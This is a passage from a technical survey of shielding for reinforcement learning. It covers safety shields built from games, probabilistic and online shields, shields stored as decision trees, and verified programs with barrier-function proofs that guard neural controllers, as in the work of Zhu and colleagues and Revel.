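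Suppose the valve must stay open for one more second. At 98 litres, the tank could gain 2 litres and reach its limit, so the algorithm removes that state. It also removes the state at 96 litres with two seconds to go, because the tank could move from there into the state just removed. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to that second state, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the tank to losing up to 3 litres, so when the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

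The finished shield allows an action only if the next state is certain to lie in the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, given the model, this is the least interference possible. For every action the shield blocks, some environment that fits the model could lead to a violation of the rule, whatever the policy did afterwards.

### Offering actions or correcting them

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. With the tank at 95 litres and the valve closed, the list contains only "closed". A post-posed shield checks the policy's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the policy picks "open" at 95 litres, the shield sends "closed" to the valve.

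A preemptive shield needs a policy that can accept a changing list of actions, but a post-posed shield works with any policy, even one that is already trained, because it only intercepts the output.

During training, however, it is unclear what the learner should record when the shield replaces its action. It can record a penalty for the unsafe action, or credit that action with the reward that the replacement earned. If it credits the unsafe action, the finished policy may propose unsafe actions freely, because the shield has always replaced them with safe ones. Penalties discourage such proposals but don't guarantee that they stop. Under either scheme, the shield must stay in place after training.

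A learning algorithm can still converge when a shield overrides its unsafe actions. The shield and the environment together behave like another environment, so an algorithm that converges in general also converges with the shield in place. This argument requires that the learner can observe the shield's internal state and that the shield chooses replacement actions by a fixed rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task. Where they report the time, computing a shield took about two seconds or less. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid had bombs, and the other had a moving opponent. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards. In the grid with the opponent, only one learner found the best path. It ranked three actions at each step, the shield picked the first safe one, and the learner received no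 penalties for corrections. Learners that proposed a single action, or received penalties, settled on worse paths.

In a driving task, the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, learners found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the score was about the same as without the shield.

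These results show that a shield can help learning, but the conditions were favourable. The grid-world shields used exact models, and the Seaquest shield read the simulator's internal state while the network received only the screen image.

### How much freedom a shield leaves

Two safe shields can restrict the policy by different amounts. The point on a line, for example, moves 0.1 left or right at each step and must keep |x| at or below 0.5. A shield can use any set of safe states in which every state has an action that stays in the set, and allow only such actions.

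| Set the point must stay in | Shield allows "right" | Shield allows "left" |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5, the whole safe range | up to x = 0.4 | down to x = −0.4 |
| −0.3 to 0.3, an invariant of the one-test tree | up to x = 0.2 | down to x = −0.2 |

Both shields keep the point safe forever, but the one built from the whole safe range is more permissive, meaning it leaves the policy more actions. If the network had learned to collect a reward at x = 0.4, the narrower shield would always prevent the point from reaching it. The most permissive safe shield uses the entire winning region, which here is the whole safe range because the point has no momentum.

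A more permissive shield is riskier if the model is wrong. If the real step were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the wider shield would let the point move from 0.4 to 0.6, which is unsafe. The narrower shield would allow a move right only from 0.2 or below, so the point would reach 0.4 at most, which is still safe.

In larger systems, the winning region may be too hard to compute, and engineers may have to use whatever invariant they can prove. Methods that guard a network with a verified program use such an invariant as their safe set, so they may block many harmless actions.

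### When harm can only be made unlikely

On an icy road, every action may carry some small chance of a crash. A classical shield, which forbids any chance of harm, could then block almost everything. Probabilistic shields accept a small risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′)

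where m(s′) is the lowest probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from s′ that any policy can achieve. The risk therefore assumes that the policy will behave as safely as possible after this one action. The shield allows every action whose risk is at most a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

Few reinforcement learning researchers had used such shields, partly because the software required expertise in formal methods. Pranger and Könighofer's Python library, TempestPy, computes a shield from a model and a safety property and attaches it to standard training code. Users still have to write the model in a specialized language, except for a family of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe, where the software generates it automatically.

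In one of these grid worlds, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of sliding in the direction the tile tilts. Agents trained behind shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training. In the other grid world, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield allowed no risk, even if the opponent made the worst possible moves. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture reliably. Each result averages five training runs. The software lists every state of the model, which limits it to small state spaces.

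A threshold on each action does not limit the risk over a whole run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* with a three-stage task. In each of the first two stages, the policy can take a harmless action or one that causes harm with probability 0.1. The third stage causes harm with probability 0.1 whatever the policy does. Suppose the acceptable total risk is 0.2. One risky action followed by the third stage gives a total of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so a shield with a threshold of 0.2 allows the risky action in the first stage. The same calculation applies in the second stage, so the shield allows the risky action there too. A policy that takes both causes harm with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

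A threshold in TempestPy has the same limitation unless it is zero. To enforce a limit on the whole run, a shield must account for the risks already taken.

Even a shield with perfect memory cannot do everything a classical shield does. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly door. A policy that takes the deadly door only in the left room is acceptable, and so is one that takes it only in the right room. A shield that leaves both policies alone must allow the deadly door in both rooms, but then a third policy that always takes the deadly door always comes to harm. The shield can't distinguish these policies because each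 run shows what the policy does in only one room.

A shield therefore has to assume something about how the policy would act in runs it does not observe. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would act as safely as possible. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst. It is safe, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield. Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are safe, and allowing any additional policy would make them unsafe. In the example with the two rooms, a saturated shield could use a rule, fixed in advance, that allows the deadly door only on the left.

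Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they give no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they start with a classical shield and gradually loosen it. The shield begins to allow an action it blocked in recorded runs if even the most dangerous policy it would then permit stays within the limit. The offline version uses a log of earlier runs, and the online version updates itself after each run. Updating during a run would be unsafe, because the shield could then allow the deadly door in whichever room the agent entered.

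The table shows results for agents trained to maximize reward without regard to safety. Each shield's entry gives the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The per-action shield limits how much each action may add to the lowest achievable risk.

| Task | Limit | Harm, no shield | Classical | Per-action | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
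| Slippery corridor | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% |
| Drone delivery, small | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Drone delivery, large | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

The per-action shield often behaved either like a classical shield or like no shield at all. On the large drone task it allowed more actions than the new shields and stayed within the limit, but nothing guaranteed this. The new shields gained little on the drone tasks when the agent moved at random, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a run. They use up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with about 10 for the classical shield. The online version still answered at least 700 queries per second. All of the guarantees assume that the transition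 probabilities are known exactly.

### Computing the shield during operation

A shield computed in advance must cover every state, including many that the system will never visit. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of moving objects. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the shield while the system runs, and only for states it could soon reach.

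They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all its apples first or cut the other off. A snake can change direction only at crossings. While the snake travels down a corridor, the shield uses a probabilistic model of the opponent to compute the risk of each exit from the next crossing, taking into account every position both snakes could occupy when it arrives there. If the opponent turns in the meantime, the shield updates its estimates.

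Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case. Looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds, and the time grew exponentially from there. An earlier shield for a similar game, computed in advance, took about six hours to look 10 steps ahead. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, a simple learner lost no games to collisions during training. After training, with its shield still on, it won 96 of 100 games, while a learner trained without a shield won 54.

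The method has no upper limit on computation time, so the system must be able to wait if the shield has not finished. A warehouse robot can stop at a junction, but an aircraft in flight usually can't stop. Because its horizon is finite, the shield may also allow an action that looks safe for 15 steps and then leads to a state where every option is dangerous. Computing a winning region in advance rules this out.

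### When the rules change

Safety rules can change during operation, as when a factory closes an aisle or a motor fails. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that can adapt to such changes without retraining the policy. The shield also handles requirements that something keep happening, such as regular visits to a charging station. Blocking forbidden actions can't ensure these visits, because a robot that never moves may never take a forbidden action.

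Their shield stores three kinds of instruction. The first forbids certain actions outright, and the second requires the policy to eventually stop taking certain others. The third applies to a group of actions and requires the policy to keep taking at least one of them as long as it keeps returning to the states where they are available.

The shield enforces these instructions by adjusting the policy's action probabilities. Suppose a robot heads for a reward with probability 0.9 and for the charger with probability 0.1. The charger's score starts at 0.1, and the shield adds a fixed amount to it each time the robot chooses the reward instead. If that amount is 0.05, the score after ten such choices is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Rescaling 0.9 and 0.6 so that they sum to 1 gives the charger a probability of 0.4. The count of these choices resets to zero once the robot heads for the charger. Operators can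 change the amount at any time, for example to make charging more urgent when the battery is low.

When a new rule is added, the shield merges its instructions with the existing ones. The shield also forbids any action that relies on a broken motor. After these changes, the guarantee holds only if the system is in a state from which it can still satisfy all the rules together.

Anand and colleagues ran the shield on 383 random grid worlds for 100,000 steps each. For a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited its required region much more often than one whose policy they had only made more random. Stronger enforcement led to more visits and lower rewards, especially when the region was far from the rewards. They also used the shield to direct a simulated lunar lander to its pad, but they published only recordings of this, without success rates. They did not compare their method with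 earlier shields because the software for the closest ones was not accessible.

### Storing a shield in a decision tree

A shield computed in advance can be a very large table. *SOS* (2019) gives the example of a cruise control that must follow the car in front as closely as possible while staying at least 5 metres behind it. Software solves a game to find all the safe actions in each state, then uses reinforcement learning to choose among them, much as a policy does behind a preemptive shield. The resulting controller is a list of almost six million entries, but a decision tree with 2,713 nodes represents the same controller.

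A decision tree can also store the shield if each leaf lists all the actions the shield allows instead of naming one. Ordinary tree learning would be unsafe because it labels each leaf by majority vote. If a leaf covers ten states, and braking is safe in all of them but coasting is safe in only eight, a majority vote would allow coasting in two states where it could cause a crash. The method in *SOS* lists an action only if it is safe in every state the leaf covers, so the tree needs no further safety proof.

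The tree can also shrink without becoming unsafe. If one leaf allows braking and its neighbour allows braking or coasting, a single leaf that allows only braking can replace both. The shield becomes less permissive, and performance may suffer. Pruning the cruise control's shield this way made the final controller 8% smaller, but it followed the front car about 10% less closely. In a heating task, however, some pruning improved performance, perhaps because the learner had fewer actions to search through.

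In another version of the cruise control, the shield was a 418-megabyte table. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, used standard methods to reduce it to a tree with 987 nodes. When they added tests based on the equations of motion, the tree needed only 11 nodes and the shield was as permissive as before. The small tree was readable enough to reveal a mistake in the original model. A tree with three nodes was also safe, but it only slowed the car to its minimum speed. That shield allows a single action in each state, which makes it a controller.

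A tree can also represent the winning region. Neider and Markgraf (2019), in *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers*, learn such a tree from counterexamples. This helps when there are infinitely many states, because removing them round by round might never end. In their example, the controller and the environment take turns moving a robot one unit left or right along an endless line, and the controller moves first. The robot starts between 0 and 1 and must never go below 0.

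The learner proposes a set of positions, and a checker looks for a reason to reject it. The empty set fails because it contains no starting position, and the whole line fails because it contains −1. The interval from 0 to 1 fails because every move leaves it. The interval from 0 to 2 fails because the environment can push the robot from 1 to 2. The interval from 0 to 3 passes, and a tree can describe it with only two threshold tests.

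### Depending on the shield

Shielding is useful even though the shield itself needs a proof, because the shield is easier to prove safe than the network. The game construction guarantees that the shield is correct for the given model, and the proof remains valid when the network changes. The link to the real system is the part most likely to fall outside the proof. In TempestPy, the user writes a function that translates sensor readings into model states, and a bug in that function will make the shield check the wrong state.

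Another reason to keep the shield running is that a network trained behind one may do worse without it than a network that never had one. Könighofer and colleagues trained four agents to play Snake with a reward that encouraged cutting off the opponent. Some of their shields also gave the learner a penalty of 100 for each blocked action. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training.

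| Shield during training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

When the agents played without a shield, the one that had never trained with one won the most games. The shield had protected the others from the consequences of dangerous moves, so they had not learned to avoid those moves. The penalties helped only partly, possibly because they punish a move that might lead to a collision several steps later, which is harder to learn from than the collision itself.

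With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well and lost only when the opponent finished its apples first. Training with the shield was therefore safe but did little to improve the finished agent. Where crashes do no damage, as in a simulator, it seems wiser to train without the shield and add it at deployment, so that the network learns to avoid some crashes itself in case the shield fails. On a real machine, crashes during training may be too expensive.

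The remaining objection is that a shield can get in the way of learning. In Snake, all the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded ones, which agrees with the results of Alshiekh and colleagues. But when the goal was to eat apples, agents behind the strictest shields earned slightly less than those behind a lenient one, because the strict shields kept them away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision. A shield fixed before training can't adapt to what the network turns out to do well. Revel, a later method, instead updates the shield as the network learns.

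## Guarding a network with a verified program that imitates it

A verified program that imitates a network can guard the network instead of replacing it. The shield uses the program's inductive invariant as its set of safe states and replaces the network's unsafe actions with the program's actions.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, built such guards for 15 simulated control systems. They also ran each program without the network, which allows a direct comparison between guarding a network and replacing it.

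They reasoned that a program can be very simple if it only has to keep the system safe. For example, a linear controller can make a simulated robot stand up but, unlike a network, can't learn to make it walk efficiently. All their programs therefore consist of linear formulas, sometimes with tests that choose between them.

### Fitting the program by random search

For a pendulum balanced on its end, with angle η and angular velocity ω, the program has the form

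action = θ₁η + θ₂ω

and the search has to find θ₁ and θ₂. It scores a candidate by running it in a model of the system. At each state on the way, the score falls by the squared difference between the program's action and the network's, or by a large fixed penalty if the state is unsafe. The runs are the program's own, as in DAgger.

Both numbers start at zero. The search draws a random direction δ, scores the two programs θ + νδ and θ − νδ for a small number ν, and updates

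θ ← θ + α · (score₊ − score₋) / ν · δ

where α sets the step size. Suppose θ is (−10, −5), δ is (1, −0.5), ν is 0.1 and α is 0.05. The two candidates are (−9.9, −5.05) and (−10.1, −4.95). If they score −3.0 and −2.8, the update moves θ to (−10.1, −4.95), towards the better one. The search never needs to look inside the network.

For the pendulum, it found −12.05η − 5.87ω. If the pendulum leans right and is falling further right, the formula gives a strong push to the left.

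One example suggests that using a network as an oracle can help even when the search has only two numbers to find. Zhu and colleagues looked for a safe linear program for a pendulum whose controller could only push with a strength between −1 and 1. Neither policy gradient nor random search on the reward found one, despite much tuning, but a search with a network as the oracle quickly did.

### Proving it with a barrier function

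To prove the program safe, Zhu and colleagues look for a barrier function, a polynomial E that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It must meet three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s;
- E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one step.

A run starts with E at or below zero, and E never rises, so the run can't reach a state where E is positive. The states with E ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant.

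Suppose a controller moves a point on a line halfway to zero at each step. The point starts between −0.2 and 0.2, and |x| above 0.5 is unsafe. The function E(x) = x² − 0.16 is negative at every starting position and positive at every unsafe position. One step changes E by (x/2)² − x² = −0.75x², which is never positive, so all three conditions hold. The invariant is the interval from −0.4 to 0.4.

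The third condition is stricter than safety requires. The earlier tree, which always moves the point 0.1 towards or past zero, moves it from 0.02 to −0.08. This raises x², so the same E fails the condition even though the point is still safe. Failing to find a barrier function therefore doesn't show that a program is unsafe.

The user chooses only the degree of the barrier function E, usually 4, and a solver looks for the coefficients. A degree-4 polynomial in two state variables has 15 coefficients. Any weighted average of two valid barrier functions is also valid, so convex optimization keeps the search manageable. The solver checks the inequalities with the sum-of-squares method that Bastani and colleagues used to prove stability.

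### Adding a branch where the proof stops

One linear formula may not be provably safe from every starting state. In that case the algorithm proves it for some of them and makes another formula for the rest:

```
1  while some starting state is not covered:
2      s₀ ← an uncovered starting state
3      r ← the width of the whole starting region
4      repeat until a barrier function E is found:
5          fit a linear program to the network, using
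           only starting states within r of s₀
6          search for E, and halve r if there is none
7      add the program as a branch with the test E ≤ 0,
       and mark every state that passes as covered
```

An SMT solver performs the check in line 1. The uncovered state in line 2 serves as a counterexample, although it may only be a state with no proof yet.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. With position x, velocity y and control action a, it obeys

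dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The starting states have x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if either variable is outside the range from −5 to 5.

The algorithm first picked the state (−0.46, −0.36). It shrank the starting region around this state until it could prove a program safe, which gave the formula 0.39x − 1.41y and the barrier function

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680

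The solver then found a starting state that this proof does not cover, (2.249, 2), where E₁ is about 1,129. Starting from there, the algorithm produced a second formula, 0.88x − 2.34y, with the barrier function

E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619

At (2.249, 2), E₂ is about −164, so the second branch covers this state. It does not cover every start either. At (−2.5, 2), for instance, E₂ is about 104 while E₁ is negative. Together the two branches cover the whole starting region, and the finished program is:

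```
if E₁(x, y) ≤ 0:         a = 0.39x − 1.41y
else if E₂(x, y) ≤ 0:    a = 0.88x − 2.34y
else:                    abort
```

Switching between the branches is safe. While the program uses the second formula, the state stays where E₂ ≤ 0. If the state also enters the region where E₁ ≤ 0, the program switches to the first formula, which keeps it there. A run from any of the starting states therefore never reaches the last line.

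The algorithm may run forever, since r can keep shrinking without a proof. It did finish on all 15 benchmarks.

### When the program takes over

The proof covers only the program, so a shield has to check the network's actions. At every step, the shield uses the model to predict the state the network's action would lead to. If that state lies in the invariant, the network acts; otherwise, the program acts.

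Suppose the oscillator is at (2.5, 2), where E₂ is about −7, and each step lasts 0.01 time units. If the network pushes with strength 5, the next state is about (2.52, 1.86). E₂ is about −15 there, so the shield allows the push. With strength 20, the next state would be about (2.52, 2.01), where both barrier functions are positive. The shield rejects this push and uses the program's second formula instead, which gives a push of −2.48 and lowers E₂ to about −26.

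The rejected push might have been harmless, because (2.52, 2.01) is far from the limits at 5. The shield rejected it because there is no proof that the program can keep the system safe from that state. When the oscillator is at rest, the two invariants together cover positions from about −2.7 to 2.7, roughly half of the safe range.

### Results on fifteen systems

Zhu and colleagues ran each of the 15 systems 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. They measured performance as the average number of steps until the system settled into a steady state. All 15 systems settled faster under the guarded network than under the program alone.

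On seven of the systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The shield only added computing time there, so the comparison is between a network and a linear program. On three of the seven, the program was only 3% to 6% slower, but on a data-centre cooling task it took 40.1 steps and the network took 14.6. The table shows the other eight systems. Failures are those of the network without a shield, and extra time is the running time the shield added.

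| System | Variables | Branches | Failures | Interventions | Extra time | Steps, guarded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 | 10% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 | 5% | 146 | 514 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1 | 36 | 64 | 9% | 375 | 644 |
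| Four-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 3% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Filtered oscillator | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 694 | 1,135 |

The shield prevented every failure. Across all 15 systems, the program's median settling time was 36% longer than the guarded network's. The shield increased running time by between 2% and 10% on every system except the filtered oscillator, which is a different system from the Duffing example.

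On the filtered oscillator, the network kept crossing the safety limit, so the shield intervened often. About 74% of its interventions stopped unsafe actions. Zhu and colleagues attribute the unnecessary ones to the penalty for unsafe states. When a network makes many unsafe decisions, this penalty outweighs the reward for imitating it, and the program becomes more cautious than necessary.

They also attribute the 21% extra time to the interventions, but the checks probably account for much of it. The shield overrode fewer than 2% of the network's decisions, yet it had to predict and check the next state for every one. Each check can take a lot of computation, since a degree-4 polynomial in 18 variables can have 7,315 terms.

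The program sometimes has to intervene more than once. In the eight-car platoon, the network often proposed another unsafe action right after a correction, so the program had to act several times before the cars reached a state that the network could handle.

### More flexible barrier functions

A barrier function of higher degree can follow the boundary of the safe region more closely and leave the network more freedom, but it has many more coefficients. Zhu and colleagues varied the degree on three systems, with a two-hour limit for finding the barrier function. Each table entry gives the number of interventions, then the extra running time.

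| System | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | none found | 40,542, 8% | 30,787, 9% |
| Self-driving car | none found | 128,851, 7% | 123,671, 27% |
| Eight-car platoon | 43,952, 8% | 37,990, 9% | none found |

Polynomials of degree 2 were too simple for two of the systems. Moving from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced interventions by 24% on the pendulum but by only 4% on the self-driving car, where the extra running time almost quadrupled. For the platoon's 16 variables, a polynomial can have 4,845 terms at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8, which explains why the solver ran out of time.

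These counts are much higher than those in the main experiment, where the pendulum needed 65 interventions. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the counts are useful only for comparing degrees.

### A new guard for a changed environment

When the environment changes, engineers can replace the guard and keep the network. Zhu and colleagues tested this with larger networks that had each taken at least 1,500 seconds to train.

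| Change | Failures, network alone | Time to build the new guard | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
| Pendulum, 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Pendulum, 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| Self-driving car, new obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

Every new guard was a single linear formula and took less than half as long to build as a network took to train, but the algorithm needed a model of the changed system. With the new obstacle, the guard intervened over 100 times per run because the network had never been trained to avoid it. Retraining might be worth the time in that case, since a network trained with the obstacle would presumably need fewer corrections.

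In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a shield with repairing the network's safety proof around each new obstacle, changing the network there if necessary. They tested both over 200 runs, and neither controller was a program. With three new obstacles on one benchmark, repairing and checking took 96 seconds in total, while the shield's checks and interventions took 573 seconds. The repaired network earned an average reward of 54.6 and always succeeded, while the shielded network averaged 51.3 and succeeded in 97% of runs. With one obstacle, both always succeeded and their rewards differed by less than 2%. A shield may therefore be good enough for rare or temporary dangers, but its computing time adds up when the network meets the same obstacle on every run.

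### How much the comparison proves

The results on the 15 systems show that a guarded network can be safe and faster than its guard. They are weaker evidence against replacing networks with programs in general, because these programs were not meant to perform well alone. Each branch of the programs is linear, and the search penalized unsafe states far more heavily than poor imitation. Richer programs can do better on their own. VIPER's trees matched their oracles on Pong and cart-pole, and PROPEL's programs were as fast as the networks on two of the three tracks where both finished.

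Settling time is also only one measure of performance. A controller that settles quickly might use more energy or push harder than one that settles slowly. Zhu and colleagues report no settling times for the networks without a shield, so it is unclear how much the interventions slowed them down. This matters most for the filtered oscillator, which had about 94 interventions per run.

A follow-up, *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021), measured reward instead. The guarded networks earned 1.2 to 31 times as much reward as the guards alone. This comparison is even more one-sided, because the guards were linear controllers designed only for safety, while the reward also covered other goals, such as keeping a drone moving.

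These experiments were all in simulation, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports a test on a physical robot that had to follow a path. A certified controller guarded a network trained by behavioural cloning, and the combination stayed safe even when faults were deliberately introduced. The system switches between several certified controllers, each safe in a different region, to give the network more freedom, which is also the purpose of a program's branches.

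### When the network is worse than its guard

This kind of guard prevents unsafe actions but still allows safe, ineffective ones, so if the network is poorly trained, the program may do better alone. Zhu's experiments could not show this because every network was faster than the program that imitated it.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) varies the quality of the network. The fallback is a hand-designed controller that is certain to reach a goal eventually, and the network and fallback together are guaranteed to reach it too. The guarantee does not cover safety, because the system may pass through dangerous states on the way.

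Their switching rule uses the value function from the network's training. The network acts when the estimated value of the current state exceeds the best value recorded so far by a set margin. When it doesn't, the network acts with a probability that shrinks over the run, and the fallback acts the rest of the time. The table shows average returns for one cautious setting, under which every run reached the goal. Returns closer to zero are better.

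| Task | Network's training | Fallback alone | Network alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | poor | −373 | −1,096 | −376 |
| Pendulum | good | −373 | −341 | −203 |
| Cart-pole, swinging up | poor | −763 | −1,156 | −614 |
| Cart-pole, swinging up | good | −763 | −625 | −481 |
| Underwater vehicle | poor | −660 | −5,824 | −1,889 |
| Underwater vehicle | good | −660 | −539 | −498 |

Across four tasks and six settings, combining a well-trained network with the fallback beat the fallback alone in 23 of 24 cases. With a poorly trained network, the combination beat the fallback in one case and did worse in 15. On the pendulum, the combination with the well-trained network earned a much higher return than either controller alone, even though the fallback chose about 85% of the actions. The well-trained network alone reached the goal in 77% of runs.

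A robot guaranteed to reach its goal eventually may still reach it late. In a setting that relied heavily on the network, a robot that collects treasure on its way was at its goal at the end of only 6% of runs, even with a good network.

These results suggest measuring the program alone before adding the network. If the program performs almost as well, as it does on three of Zhu's simplest systems, it can replace the network, so there is no need to run both and check every step. If the network performs much better, the guard is worth the extra computation. Proving in advance that the network is safe in some states can reduce that computation. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), the shield checks actions only in states where the network was not proved safe offline.

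### Does the guard need to imitate the network?

The proof would hold for any safe program, whether or not it resembles the network. Zhu and colleagues imitate the network because they expect the resulting guard to interrupt it less. A program that imitates the network should tend to keep the system in the same states the network would, so the program's invariant should include more of those states. They did not test this expectation against a guard built without imitation.

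The main alternative is a classical linear quadratic regulator. Zhu and colleagues found that such controllers often broke the safety rules, because the method ignores which states are unsafe. Xiong and Jagannathan avoid this problem by generating many such controllers and searching for a provably safe sequence of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also uses a linear quadratic regulator as the backup, and its safety proof makes no assumptions about the network.

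Imitation can even make the proof harder to find. Xiong and Jagannathan trained two networks to control a pendulum, rewarding one only for staying safe and the other for also keeping the pendulum moving. They distilled 50 linear controllers from each network and tried to verify them with the 2019 tool. They verified 35 of the controllers that imitated the first network and none of those that imitated the second. The second network had to balance safety against motion, and its linear imitations apparently could not do both. An oracle trained for performance may therefore be a poor model for a program meant only to keep the system safe.

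## Relearning the shield while the network trains

Zhu and colleagues built each guard after training its network, so the guard could not make training safer. Alshiekh and colleagues used shields that protected the system while the network learned, but they could not adapt to what it learned.

A third approach combines verification and shielding in one loop. A shield protects the network while it trains, a program then imitates the improved policy, and a proof about that program yields the next shield. Greg Anderson, Abhinav Verma and colleagues introduced this design in 2020 in an algorithm called Revel. They considered it computationally infeasible to verify a neural network repeatedly during training, so Revel verifies only programs.

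### A network, a program and an invariant

Revel's policy combines a network f, a program g and a set of states φ that is an inductive invariant of g. As with the guards of Zhu and colleagues, the program takes over if the network's action could take the system out of φ. Revel checks this with a worst-case model, which maps each state and action to a set containing every possible next state. The network acts only if the whole set lies in φ.

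Suppose a policy can move a point x along a line by any amount, and a disturbance then shifts it by up to 0.02 in either direction. The point starts between −0.2 and 0.2, and |x| above 0.5 is unsafe. The first program moves the point halfway to zero, which keeps it between −0.2 and 0.2, so that interval is an invariant. If the network proposes a move of 0.05 from x = 0.1, the point will land between 0.13 and 0.17, so the network acts. From x = 0.15, the same move could take the point to 0.22, outside the invariant, so the program acts instead and moves it 0.075 to the left.

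As with the narrower shield in the earlier example, the network can never collect a reward at 0.4. Revel tries to remove such restrictions by repeating three steps:

```
1  g ← a hand-built safe program;  φ ← its invariant
2  for t = 1 to T:
3      lift:     train a network f to imitate g, and
                 combine f, g and φ into a policy h
4      update:   improve f by policy gradient while
                 g and φ stay fixed
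5      project:  fit a new safe program g to h, and
                 compute its invariant φ
```

The loop resembles PROPEL's alternation between network and program, but Revel switches between their actions instead of adding them. The rule checks each of the network's actions before using it, so the network in line 3 does no harm if it imitates the program imperfectly. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published Revel, had worried that imperfect imitation might make the network unsafe.

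### Fitting a program inside a proven box

Revel's programs are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the state space into regions and use one linear formula in each. To fit a program more closely to the policy, the projection cuts a region in two with a flat boundary, called a cutting plane, and fits a separate formula on each side.

The new formulas must also be safe, but ordinary imitation would adjust their parameters step by step and might end at values that no one can prove safe. Revel instead proves a whole box of parameter values safe at once, by having the verifier treat each parameter as an interval. Imitation can then adjust the parameters within the box without a new proof. If a step would leave the box, Revel stops at the edge and proves a new box around that point.

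In the example, suppose the program moves the point halfway to a target m, with action 0.5(m − x). The disturbance can keep the point up to 0.04 away from the target, so every target between −0.46 and 0.46 is safe. The current m is 0, and a target of 0.3 would imitate the network best. If the verifier proves that the box of targets from −0.2 to 0.2 is safe, the first step can raise m only to 0.2. A second box, from 0 to 0.4, lets m reach 0.3. The new program has an invariant from −0.2 to 0.34, so the network can explore further right in the next round. A later round could raise m to 0.4 and bring the reward within reach.

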